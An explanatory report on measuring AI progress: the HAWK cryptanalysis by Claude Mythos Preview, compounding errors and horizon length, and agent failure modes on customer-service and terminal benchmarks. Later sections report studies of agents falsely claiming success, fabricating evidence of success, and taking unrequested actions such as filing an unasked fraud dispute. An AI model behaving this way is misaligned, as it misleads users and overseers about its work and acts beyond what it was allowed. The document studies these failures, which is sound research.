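HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove that a message or website is authentic. It was designed to resist attacks from quantum computers, was a candidate to become a US standard, and had survived two years of expert review. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a much faster attack on it. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

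HAWK's security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make an attack possible, but they hadn't established whether HAWK's lattice had such a symmetry that could be found efficiently. Mythos Preview found one, which cut the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Attacks on the larger versions remain impractical and no working product used HAWK, but it would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended.

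Several copies of the model worked as agents in a shared harness. They could read published papers, run calculations in Python and the mathematics program Sage, and exchange messages. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Human input was mostly project management, such as advice on keeping track of ideas and choosing software to check the results.

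The agents gained new information by acting. They began with a long literature review, then used calculations to find out which ideas held up. One agent dismissed the central idea as infeasible, but a second found a way to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed that the attack worked. Revision seems to have been essential, since the agents might well have abandoned the idea if the first agent's answer had been final. They then wrote a program that carried out the whole attack. Such an attack either recovers the key or fails, so the program could expose a mistake that a persuasive written argument might hide.

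Anthropic's other result from the same announcement shows how useful that last test was. Mythos Preview also improved an attack on a deliberately weakened form of AES, a standard encryption method. The attack is far too demanding to run, so nobody could confirm it by breaking a key. The model developed it in about a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct.

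The HAWK result is strong evidence that agents can carry out long technical investigations. It is weaker evidence of an agentic breakthrough, because one success doesn't establish a success rate, and so can't show a trend. Anthropic says models could not break even the most basic ciphers a year earlier, which suggests a sharp change. But nobody has reported how the same model does on this problem in a single response, or how an older model does with the same harness and $100,000. The work also benefited from several agents and some human guidance. Anthropic and academic partners have built a benchmark, CryptanalysisBench, that could supply the missing comparisons.

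Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) reports that the new model designed three working electronic devices and wrote a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. These are again selected successes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, found that the model performed barely better than Claude Opus 5.5 on some benchmarks and much better on others, including the Remote Labor Index.

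### The same models on static tests

GPQA Diamond is a static benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's models reached 94% on it with the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic considers it saturated. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra lists scores for the same pair of models on this test and on agentic ones. The last column below shows what share of the remaining gap to 100% Astra closed.

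| Benchmark | Type | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Static | 94.6% | 96.0% | 26% |
| HealthBench Professional (medical answers) | Static | 60.5% | 63.4% | 7% |
| MRCR, 512,000 to 1 million tokens (recall from a long text) | Static | 73.8% | 96.3% | 86% |
| BrowseComp (web research) | Agentic | 90.4% | 91.5% | 11% |
| Agents' Last Exam (professional work) | Agentic | 53.6% | 59.3% | 12% |
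| OSWorld 2.0, partial score | Agentic | 65.7% | 72.6% | 20% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Agentic | 37.3% | 57.9% | 33% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Agentic | 22.4% | 64.6% | 54% |

The two models are 42 points apart on Terminal-Bench-Science but look almost equally capable on GPQA, where the gain is 1.4 points, or about three questions. That gain is no larger than the disagreement between sources about a single model, since OpenAI's table gives Fable 5 a GPQA score of 92.6% and Mowshowitz gives it 94%.

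The contrast is partly a ceiling effect, since a model that starts at 94.6% can gain at most 5.4 points. As a share of the points still available, the gains on GPQA and Terminal-Bench 4.0 are similar, at 26% and 33%, although GPQA's percentage is unreliable because so few points were left. Scores on BrowseComp, an agentic benchmark, were also near the ceiling and changed by only 1.1 points.

Scores on static tests can also rise sharply when they have enough room to improve. In MRCR, the model must reproduce one of several similar passages hidden in a very long conversation, in a single response. Astra improved by 22.5 points on MRCR, more than on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Anthropic's models showed a similar pattern earlier in the year. Mythos 5 scored 59.0% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, 9.2 points above Opus 4.8. That lead was smaller than its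 11.1-point lead on SWE-bench Pro, but larger than its leads of 5.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 1.6 points on OSWorld-Verified.

Agentic gains were uneven as well. On Agents' Last Exam, Astra scored less than six points higher than Sol, even though Sol had left plenty of room for improvement. These figures show that GPQA can no longer distinguish between models that differ enormously on some long tasks, but they do not support a general rule that agentic ability is rising while single-response ability stands still.

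## How small gains per step become long tasks

GPT-6 Astra answered only about three more GPQA Diamond questions correctly than GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored far higher on some long tasks. Arithmetic alone can produce a contrast like this, because a long task needs many steps to go right, and a small fall in the error rate per step can greatly increase the number of steps a model completes.

### Compounding without repair

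Step accuracy, p, is the probability that a model carries out one step of a task correctly. Suppose that p is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects them. The chance of getting t steps right is then p^t. At 99% step accuracy, a model completes 10 steps without error about 90% of the time, but 100 steps only about 37% of the time.

Horizon length, H, is the number of steps a model can complete in a row at a stated success rate s. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms of both sides gives:

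H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% success rate and p = 0.90, the horizon length is −0.693 / −0.105, or about 7 steps. The table gives the horizon length for other values.

| Step accuracy | 50% success | 80% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | Less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

On a single-turn test, a rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of 0.9 points, or fewer than two questions on GPQA Diamond. If per-step accuracy p rises by the same amount, the 50% horizon, which is the number of steps a model has a 50% chance of completing without error, grows tenfold, from 69 steps to 693. When p is high, this horizon is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

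Sinha and colleagues point out that the horizon can therefore grow exponentially while step accuracy seems to level off. Doubling the horizon from 64 steps to 128 takes a gain of 0.54 percentage points in step accuracy, and doubling it again to 256 takes only 0.27. Each further doubling needs about half the previous gain.

The last column of the table matters to anyone who needs near-certain success. A model with 99.9% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a 693-step task, but it can complete only about 10 steps if it must succeed 99% of the time.

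### Adding repair

Agents can often repair their mistakes, as SWE-agent did when it retried a rejected edit. Suppose an agent detects and repairs a fraction r of its errors before they do any harm. The harmful error rate is then:

(1 − p)(1 − r)

With p = 0.99 and r = 0.9, this is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, which again gives a 50% horizon of about 693 steps. The horizon has grown tenfold with no change in single-step accuracy, so a test that scores the model's first answer to each question would show no progress.

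This is only an illustration, because it leaves out the steps needed to fix errors. If each error takes five extra steps to fix, a 1% error rate lengthens the task by only about 5%. Fixing an error takes many more steps if the agent discovers at step 300 that it misread a file at step 20. It also can't undo some errors, such as an email sent to the wrong person.

We also cannot safely assume that r is high. Chen and colleagues report that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by checking it without outside feedback. An agent that can run a test suite will probably catch many more of its errors than one writing a market forecast.

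The formula also treats an error that is not repaired as permanent. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, describes an alternative in which a model that goes off track has some chance of recovering at every later step. If the model has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and a 10% chance of returning, its chance of being on track levels off near 91% (0.10 / 0.11) as the task gets longer. When only the final state counts, this is also its chance of success, which therefore does not fall towards zero.

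### The running-total experiment

Sinha and colleagues published the main experiment on this question in September 2025. They wanted to separate execution (carrying out a plan) from planning and knowledge. A model that fails a long coding task might have chosen a bad approach, lacked a fact or made a mistake in carrying out the plan, and the final score does not show which.

In their task, the prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both words is 57. The researchers supply the plan (which words to add, in order) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so a wrong total is almost always a failure of execution.

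The tests used two families of open-weight models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, which answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant step accuracy of 99% would have taken about 69 turns to reach that point.

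Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, although their first-turn scores were almost the same. This is good evidence that models with similar single-step scores can differ greatly in horizon length.

Models were almost perfect at looking up numbers, and at adding pairs of numbers, when they did only one of these and kept no running total. Accuracy declined slowly when they had to add each new number to a running total, and faster when they also had to look the number up. Models seem to struggle mainly with keeping track of a changing value while doing something else.

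### Errors that lead to more errors

The models also became less accurate as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its last reported total, even if that total was already wrong. The decline was therefore not just the result of old mistakes carried forward.

One possible cause was the growing length of the context. Another was its content, since the model rereads any earlier mistakes at every turn. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

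Length had some effect, since accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even with an entirely correct history. Accuracy fell further as the researchers added more errors to a history of the same length. They call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make errors when its context contains its own earlier ones. Self-conditioning persisted in much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history but still got worse after a faulty one.

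In this experiment, thinking stopped earlier errors from lowering later accuracy. Developers use reinforcement learning to train thinking models to write out their reasoning before they answer. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. The training may have made them less likely to continue the pattern in their context. Alternatively, the setup may have helped by deleting the reasoning from earlier turns, so that the model reasoned afresh each turn. Limiting a non-thinking model's context to the most recent turns also reduced the effect of earlier errors, which supports the second explanation.

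The researchers then measured the longest list of words that each model could add correctly in a single response at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, none of the large models they tested could handle more than six words. With it, GPT-5 handled 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

If the error rate were constant and errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean one error in about 9,750 steps (99.99% step accuracy), and Claude 4 Sonnet's one in about 1,940 (99.95%). That small difference in accuracy makes GPT-5's horizon about five times as long, but detecting it with a test of single steps would take well over 10,000 questions.

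These are 2025 models that their developers have since replaced, so the figures are no guide to current limits.

### What later studies found

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) confirms that errors in the context can cause more errors, but suggests that thinking is a less complete remedy than it had seemed. It gave 11 thinking models one or two incorrect solutions to a problem, told them to check these, and asked for a new solution. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20%. On 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics contest, one incorrect solution reduced the score of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, from 52% to 19%. GPT-5's score fell only from 88% to 82%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 94% to 90%.

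When Cheng and colleagues told open-weight models that the earlier solution was wrong, most still did worse than when they saw no earlier solution. Detecting an error therefore doesn't always enable a model to fix it, so r should count only the errors that a model both detects and fixes. The incorrect solutions came from a few open-weight models, so most of the models tested were reading another model's mistakes. The models also saw a whole faulty argument, which may be harder to disregard than a wrong total.

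A single value for p can also hide large differences between the parts of a step. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, on processing 400 records one by one. The model had to number each record, add two figures and say whether it had seen the record's code before. It made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Its error rate at recognising repeated codes rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, partly because some of the later repeats were much further apart.

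Serval then made one of the model's own record numbers ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the correct number came before each later record, all 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps. In this small model, outside information raised r for that error from close to zero to close to one.

Models can also do much better than the early results suggest. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) asked the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to compute MD5, a method for turning text into a short fingerprint. Tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to carry four large numbers correctly through 196 dependent tool calls, and one wrong digit would make the answer wrong. It got the right fingerprint in 21 of the 34 runs that produced one (62%), whereas 99% accuracy on each step would predict 14%.

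Another 71 runs produced no answer because the model looped or stopped early, or the researchers abandoned the run during development. Counting all of them as failures lowers the success rate from 62% to 20%, so 62% is a favorable estimate. The success rate fell sharply when the software deleted the model's earlier reasoning, whereas similar deletions may have helped in the running-total task. Old reasoning can contain mistakes as well as information the model still needs.

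Real agents show something like self-conditioning too. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed attempts on three agentic benchmarks. They judged that the agent had repeated or built on its own mistakes in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These are rough estimates, since it is often unclear in such tasks which step was the mistake.

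### The illusion of slowing progress

Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Gains on these tests shrink as scores approach 100%. But accuracy per step compounds over a long task, so even shrinking gains can greatly increase the length of the tasks an agent can finish. If an agent's economic value depends on that length, flattening scores on short tests are poor evidence that AI's usefulness is growing more slowly.

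A benchmark question is rarely a step in a real task, which weakens the argument's use of short-test scores as a guide to step accuracy. An agent's next step may be just to open a file. Putting Astra's GPQA score of 96% into the formula gives a 50% horizon of 17 steps, which is far too low for an agent that can work for hours. The score may have levelled off because the remaining questions are unusually hard or faulty, in which case the last few points are a poor measure of accuracy on ordinary steps.

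Real steps aren't independent, which is a problem for the compounding premise. Self-conditioning makes the horizon shorter than p^t predicts, because one error raises the chance of the next. Other kinds of dependence make it longer. Suppose average step accuracy is 99%, but half of all runs are on easy tasks with no errors and half have 98% step accuracy. About 57% of runs will complete 100 steps, compared with 37% if every run had 99%. Errors can also cluster at particular points, a pattern that a constant error rate describes badly. In seven of Pai and Xian's longer runs, the model skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47 of the 64 in the calculation.

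An agent's ability to repair its errors further weakens the link between step accuracy and horizon length. An agent with 99.5% step accuracy that never repairs an error has a 50% horizon of about 138 steps, while an agent with 99% step accuracy that repairs nine in ten errors has one of about 693 steps. This is an objection to the formula, but it supports the conclusion, because a single-turn test would rank the first agent higher even though the second can complete longer tasks.

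Another objection is that people can often split a long task into short ones. This applies even to the test in which GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers, since a model can add the numbers in groups and combine the results. Sinha and colleagues therefore ran a second test with a chain of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel. The results were similar. Models could not multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but managed much longer chains with it.

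Splitting has a larger effect when a harness does it. In the million-move puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues accepted an answer once it was k votes ahead of every alternative. If a call is right with probability p and all wrong calls give the same answer, the vote picks the right move with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, voting picks the wrong move about once in a billion steps, so the system would finish all 1,048,575 moves about 99.9% of the time. Without voting, its chance of finishing would be effectively zero. The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even a much longer task would need few extra votes per step.

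Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one and different calls rarely make the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues found no shared errors when they ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled steps, although one step of the full puzzle needed 18 rounds of voting. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped only slightly in the running-total task, perhaps because the model read the same long history for every vote at a given turn and so repeated the same error.

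Harnesses can also help a model by controlling what it reads. *LEAD* (2026) reports that isolating each step improved the reliability of execution more than just shortening the context. Its method also has the model look a few steps ahead, which keeps enough context to correct errors. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) proposes compaction after every stretch of reasoning, so the model always works from a short text. Testing the model without its harness would not detect gains from methods like these.

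The premise about economic value is the weakest. Sinha and colleagues support it by noting that employers often pay people for their time. But the hours a task takes don't reliably indicate how many dependent steps it has, and a model that completes long tasks only 50% of the time is worth little where mistakes are expensive.

The argument shows that scores on short tests can flatten while models improve rapidly on long tasks. Researchers still have to measure performance on long tasks directly to find out whether it is improving that fast.

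### The argument that compounding errors doom long tasks

Yann LeCun, a machine learning researcher then at Meta and New York University, had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same formula. He presented it in March 2023 at a New York University debate, *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, with a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed". An autoregressive model produces one token at a time based on the tokens before it.

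*Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), a later set of lecture slides, gives the reasoning. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. This probability falls exponentially with length, and LeCun calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". At an error rate of 0.1% per token, a 1,000-token answer would be correct only 37% of the time.

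*Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a forum post with a long discussion, includes a fuller version of the argument. Models first train on text written by people, so a model's own mistakes lead it into situations unlike anything in that text. In one example, a chatbot commenting on a chess game falsely writes that a player has captured the queen, and its later moves follow from that claim. This closely resembles self-conditioning. A supporter of LeCun's view argued that fixing the problem would require an enormous collection of model mistakes with corrections, which would probably never exist.

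Reinforcement learning has since provided a partial substitute, because a model's successful attempts in training can include recoveries from its own mistakes. Critics in the same discussion also noted that a model reasoning in writing can revise a wrong answer, so the chance of a correct final answer can rise as the text gets longer.

LeCun has qualified the argument at times. According to an attendee's notes, *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern* (2023), he conceded that adding a planner or a chain of thought could solve the problem. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. But in September 2025 he repeated that autoregressive language models "are doomed", according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*. In April 2026 he still saw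 language models as essentially a dead end, according to Brown University (2026), but his objection there was that they lack a model of how the world works.

Both sides accept the algebra but disagree about how low the harmful error rate can go and whether errors stay unrepaired. Miranda proposes settling this by plotting success against task length. If the error rate is constant and errors are permanent, each extra step should reduce the chance of success by the same proportion. Success should fall more slowly than that if models recover from their errors.

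The evidence so far counts against the pessimistic reading as a general forecast. One of OpenAI's October 2026 proofs runs to 62 pages, or roughly 25,000 tokens. If each token had a 0.1% chance of introducing a permanent error, the chance of writing the proof correctly would be about one in 70 billion, so luck could not explain it even across a few thousand attempted problems. Either the model's error rate per token is far lower than that, or it repairs most of its errors, and the finished proof doesn't show which.

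Compounding errors remain a serious problem where nothing exposes them. Serval's model never corrected its count by itself, and thinking models still followed faulty solutions after being told to check them. But the HAWK agents could correct one another and test the finished attack by running it. The pessimistic argument is weakest for long tasks with checks of this kind. It is stronger for work such as a long policy analysis, where an early error may go unnoticed until someone acts on the conclusion.

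## What a single answer does not test

Static benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning. An agent may also have to find missing facts, keep track of unfinished work, fix its own mistakes, decide when to stop, and avoid changing anything outside its task. Chen and colleagues report that on long tasks, models that can solve very hard reasoning problems in one response still lose track of earlier decisions, drift from the goal, and declare unfinished work done.

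### A customer-service desk as a test

Customer service requires all five abilities, and much of the evidence comes from one family of benchmarks in that setting. *τ-bench* ("tau-bench"; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an online shop and an airline. The agent receives a written policy and tools that read and change a database. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer wants whichever saves more money.

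The conversation can go many ways. The grader checks whether the final database matches the only outcome that the policy and the customer's wishes allow, and whether the agent gave the customer the necessary figures.

Two later versions made the task harder. *τ²-Bench* (2025) gave the customer tools too, so both the agent and the customer can change the shared environment. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents.

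### Seeking missing information

An agent seeks missing information when it recognises that it lacks a fact it needs and acts to get it. Suppose a customer who has lost a wallet asks the bank to freeze a card. The rules for that card and its recent transactions may require the agent to cancel the card instead, even though freezing it looks right. The agent will find this out only if it looks up the policy before acting.

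The bank tasks need about 19 documents and 9.5 tool calls on average, and some of the tools are mentioned only in the documents. GPT-5.2 did best, completing 25.5% of tasks on a single attempt. When Shi and colleagues put the necessary documents in the prompt, the best score rose to 39.7%, achieved by Claude Opus 4.5. Searching therefore accounts for part of the difficulty, but the best model still failed about 60% of the tasks when it didn't have to search. The 14-point gap is only a rough measure of how much searching lowers scores, because the two scores belong to different models.

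*τ-knowledge*, an update from Sierra, the company behind these benchmarks, reports that the weakest agents search once at the start, while the strongest search again whenever the customer mentions something new. But more searching is not always better, and more precise queries let GPT-5.5 complete 37.4% of the tasks with 9.1 searches per task, compared with 19.4 searches for GPT-5.2. By December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* listed Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, twice the original best score, although differences in set-up may explain some of the rise.

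An agent can also ask the user for too much help. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026) found that when simulated users were unsure what they wanted, models often stopped early and waited for clarification instead of working out the answer themselves.

### Keeping track of what has been done

Ma and colleagues use "task state" to mean a task's requirements, the actions already completed, the files produced and the facts discovered so far. An agent that loses track of this state may repeat finished work or leave something out. Sierra reports this failure in voice agents that complete one part of a request and lose track of the rest. For example, an agent asked to change an address and cancel an order might change the address and end the call.

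Static recall tests, such as MRCR, measure something narrower because the text stays the same while the model reads it. An agent's own actions make its earlier information out of date. It may remember a file's contents perfectly but fail to register that it has since overwritten the file.

Ma and colleagues built a harness that keeps a record of the task state outside the model's context. With the same model, Qwen 3.7-Plus, the harness raised the pass rate on WeaveBench, a set of 114 computer tasks, from 51.8% to 80.7%. It also checked the work and gave each subtask a fresh context, so better record-keeping may explain only some of the gain.

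### Noticing and repairing mistakes

An agent repairs a mistake by detecting that an earlier action went wrong and changing course. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPT-5 agent that had to build a website inside a particular project folder. At step 2, its command to enter the folder failed without an error message. The agent assumed the command had worked and wrote every page in the wrong place. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save the finished site to the project's history. A one-word command that prints the current folder would have exposed the problem at step 3.

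Zhao and colleagues annotated 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench by seven models, most from 2025. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error. Error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Agents responded to at least one signal while recovery was still possible in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed ones.

The contrast probably exaggerates how often agents ignored warnings. Annotators judged in hindsight when a run had become unrecoverable. In failed runs, that point typically came around step 12, while the first visible sign of failure came around step 16. To recover in time, many of the failing agents would have had to look for problems before any error message appeared.

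*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested repair more directly. When an agent's work fell short, a simulated user listed the criteria it had failed, with reasons, and the agent tried again. Models differed in how well they used this feedback, and GPT-5.2 was among the best. Because the simulated user found the faults, a good result shows only that the agent can fix a fault once someone has pointed it out.

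### Judging when the work is finished

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) distinguishes premature termination, in which the agent stops before the task is complete, from termination miss, in which it continues after the task is complete. Premature termination does more harm when the agent also reports success, for example by announcing a refund that does not appear in the airline's database. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success.

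Advani examined 9,876 runs of τ²-bench by eight models. False success, where a model claims to have completed a task it failed, made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks, or about one in ten of all runs. It made up only 3% of failures in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. This suggests that an outside check prevents most false reports, although the telecom tasks differ in other ways too. Written reasoning did not prevent false success. Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate, at 79% of its failures, and its reasoning tended to justify the claim of success instead of testing it.

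Coding agents also fabricate evidence of success. Zhao and colleagues found this in 26% of failed runs. In 84% of those cases, the fabrication began only after the run had become unrecoverable, so it hid failures more often than it caused them.

### Avoiding unwanted side effects

An agent avoids side effects when it changes only what the task requires and the user has allowed. Sierra's example is an agent that correctly orders a replacement card and then files a fraud dispute that nobody asked for. Many models took unrequested actions like this. A static test can include questions about what a model would do, but a poor answer has no side effects.

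*WorldBench* (2026), a multilingual agentic benchmark, sorted failed runs by their main fault. Collateral edits, which are unwanted changes beyond what the task required, made up a substantial share of failures for every agent, including the strongest. τ-bench catches many such edits because it compares the whole database with the correct one, so an extra refund fails the task even if the agent did everything the customer wanted.

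This kind of grading misses violations that leave no trace, such as processing a return without first asking the customer to confirm it. Cao and colleagues, cited by Advani, found that agents broke a required procedure in between 27% and 78% of reported successes on τ-bench. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model read the full record of each run. The newest of the 15 models they tested broke the rules much less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and serious violations were rare.

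### Which failures dominate

In March 2025, METR published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which includes an early comparison of how agents fail. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read failed runs by two now-outdated models, a version of GPT-4 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and assigned each run one main cause of failure.

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
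| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Abandoning the task prematurely | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

GPT-4 often kept repeating the same failing command, and o1 rarely did. Kwa and colleagues take this as evidence that newer models adapt better to their mistakes. o1's harness may also have helped, because it had the model propose several actions and score them before choosing.

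Premature abandonment, which includes submitting work without checking it, could have doubled even if o1 did not give up more easily. o1 succeeded at more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones. The categories also divide a fixed number of failures, so a drop in one means a rise in others. Without the repeated-action failures, abandonment rises only from 8 of 19 failures (42%) to 16 of 30 (53%), a difference that could easily be chance in samples this small.

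Studies from 2026 suggest that agents now fail mainly because they check their work poorly. *Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs* (2026) sorted failed runs on terminal tasks by cause. In 42.2% of them, the agent passed tests it had written itself but silently skipped part of the instructions. In another 29.5%, it relied on a few hand-picked checks that missed unusual cases, and in 12.9% it stopped without checking anything. Only 5.1% came from repeating one command with small changes.

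Zhao and colleagues looked further back in each failed run for the error that caused the failure. The most common was acting on an unverified assumption (30.7%), followed by missing knowledge (24.0%) and neglecting a stated requirement (14.9%). In 57.9% of failures, the agent had, or could easily have obtained, the information it needed to avoid the error. The decisive error typically came at step 7 of a 27-step run, so checking only at the end would often have been too late.

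Agents still repeat themselves. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) found that repeated steps, disobeyed specifications and weak verification were among the most frequent faults in every model it tested, and that small models showed all three more often than the much larger GLM-5.2. This is compatible with METR's finding, because *Blind Spots* counted every fault in a run while METR recorded only the main cause of failure. If an agent repeated itself but failed for another reason, only *Blind Spots* would count the repetition.

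### Consistency over repeated attempts

An agent that completes a task today may fail the same task tomorrow, and an average score hides this. Researchers use two measures to bring it out. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, Yao and colleagues estimate the two as follows, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a:

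pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

For a task with six successes in ten attempts, pass@2 is 1 − 6/45, or 87%, and pass^2 is 15/45, or 33%. The overall score for each metric is its average over all tasks.

Two hypothetical agents each succeed in half of their attempts. The first has a 50% chance of completing each task. The second always completes a third of the tasks, never completes another third, and has a 50% chance on the rest.

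| Agent | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task is a coin flip | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| A third always succeed, a third never do, a third are coin flips | 50% | 67% | 33% |

An agent with an even chance of solving each task is better where a program can check every attempt. An agent that always solves some tasks and always fails the rest is usually better for customer service, where the agent gets one attempt per customer and the company can learn which requests to send to a person.

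Real agents fall between the two. In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of τ-bench's shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. With a 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have completed some tasks almost every time. Sierra reports that current models routinely exceed 80% on single attempts at the older τ-bench tasks. On the bank tasks, pass^4 rose from 9.3% for GPT-5.2 to 20.6% for GPT-5.5. Any rise in the chance of success on one attempt produces a proportionally larger rise in pass^4, so GPT-5.5 is not necessarily more consistent.

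Rabanser and colleagues use another measure, which separates consistency from success. If p is the agent's success rate on a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it does each half the time. The coin-flip agent scores 0 on average, and the other agent scores 0.67. The researchers ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task and found low consistency throughout. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models have more ways to approach a task. Rewording the instructions also made many models do worse, although most coped well with simulated tool failures.

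Faulty tasks can distort all of these figures. Earlier researchers found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. If a task's answer key is wrong, an agent that fails the task every time looks perfectly consistent, and no improvement in the agent would raise its pass^k on that task.

### Static substitutes

Researchers can test parts of these abilities without running an agent. They can show a model the log of a finished run and ask whether the task is complete, or show it a partial log and ask what has gone wrong. METR's collection includes 66 single-step tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. In one, the model has to pick out the shell script from four files with names such as run.sh and run.txt.

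Static tests are much cheaper to run, and they avoid some of the noise in agentic results. Of the 5,040 possible runs in Zhao and colleagues' study, 1,197 ended abnormally or never finished, mostly because of faults in the infrastructure or harness. A static test of error repair also gives every model the same mistake to find. In an agentic test, a strong agent may make only a few, unusually subtle errors, and so appear worse at repairing errors than a weak agent that makes many obvious ones.

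Reading logs is hard for models, so these tests can be informative. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening steps of various runs and asked whether each had already become unrecoverable. When it flagged a run, it was right 82% of the time, but it flagged at most 28.8% of the unrecoverable runs, and only 18.2% when it saw the task's name without the requirements. Advani asked five models to tell false successes from real ones in τ²-bench logs. Given one log of each kind, the best set-up would have ranked them correctly about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models tended to judge a run successful if the agent sounded confident at the end.

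A simple program that counted words and short phrases did better, at 83%. It had learned which phrases tend to accompany false success, without understanding the tasks. A model could likewise score well on a static test of judgement by relying on the wording of the logs, without checking whether the work was done.

The question in a static test also indicates where to look. When a researcher supplies a log and asks for the error, the request suggests that there may be one. The agent that built its website in the wrong folder had no such prompt, and its log did not contain the information that would have exposed the mistake. To get that information, it had to run another command without being asked. A researcher could write a static question about which command to run next, but the model would never have to act on the result.

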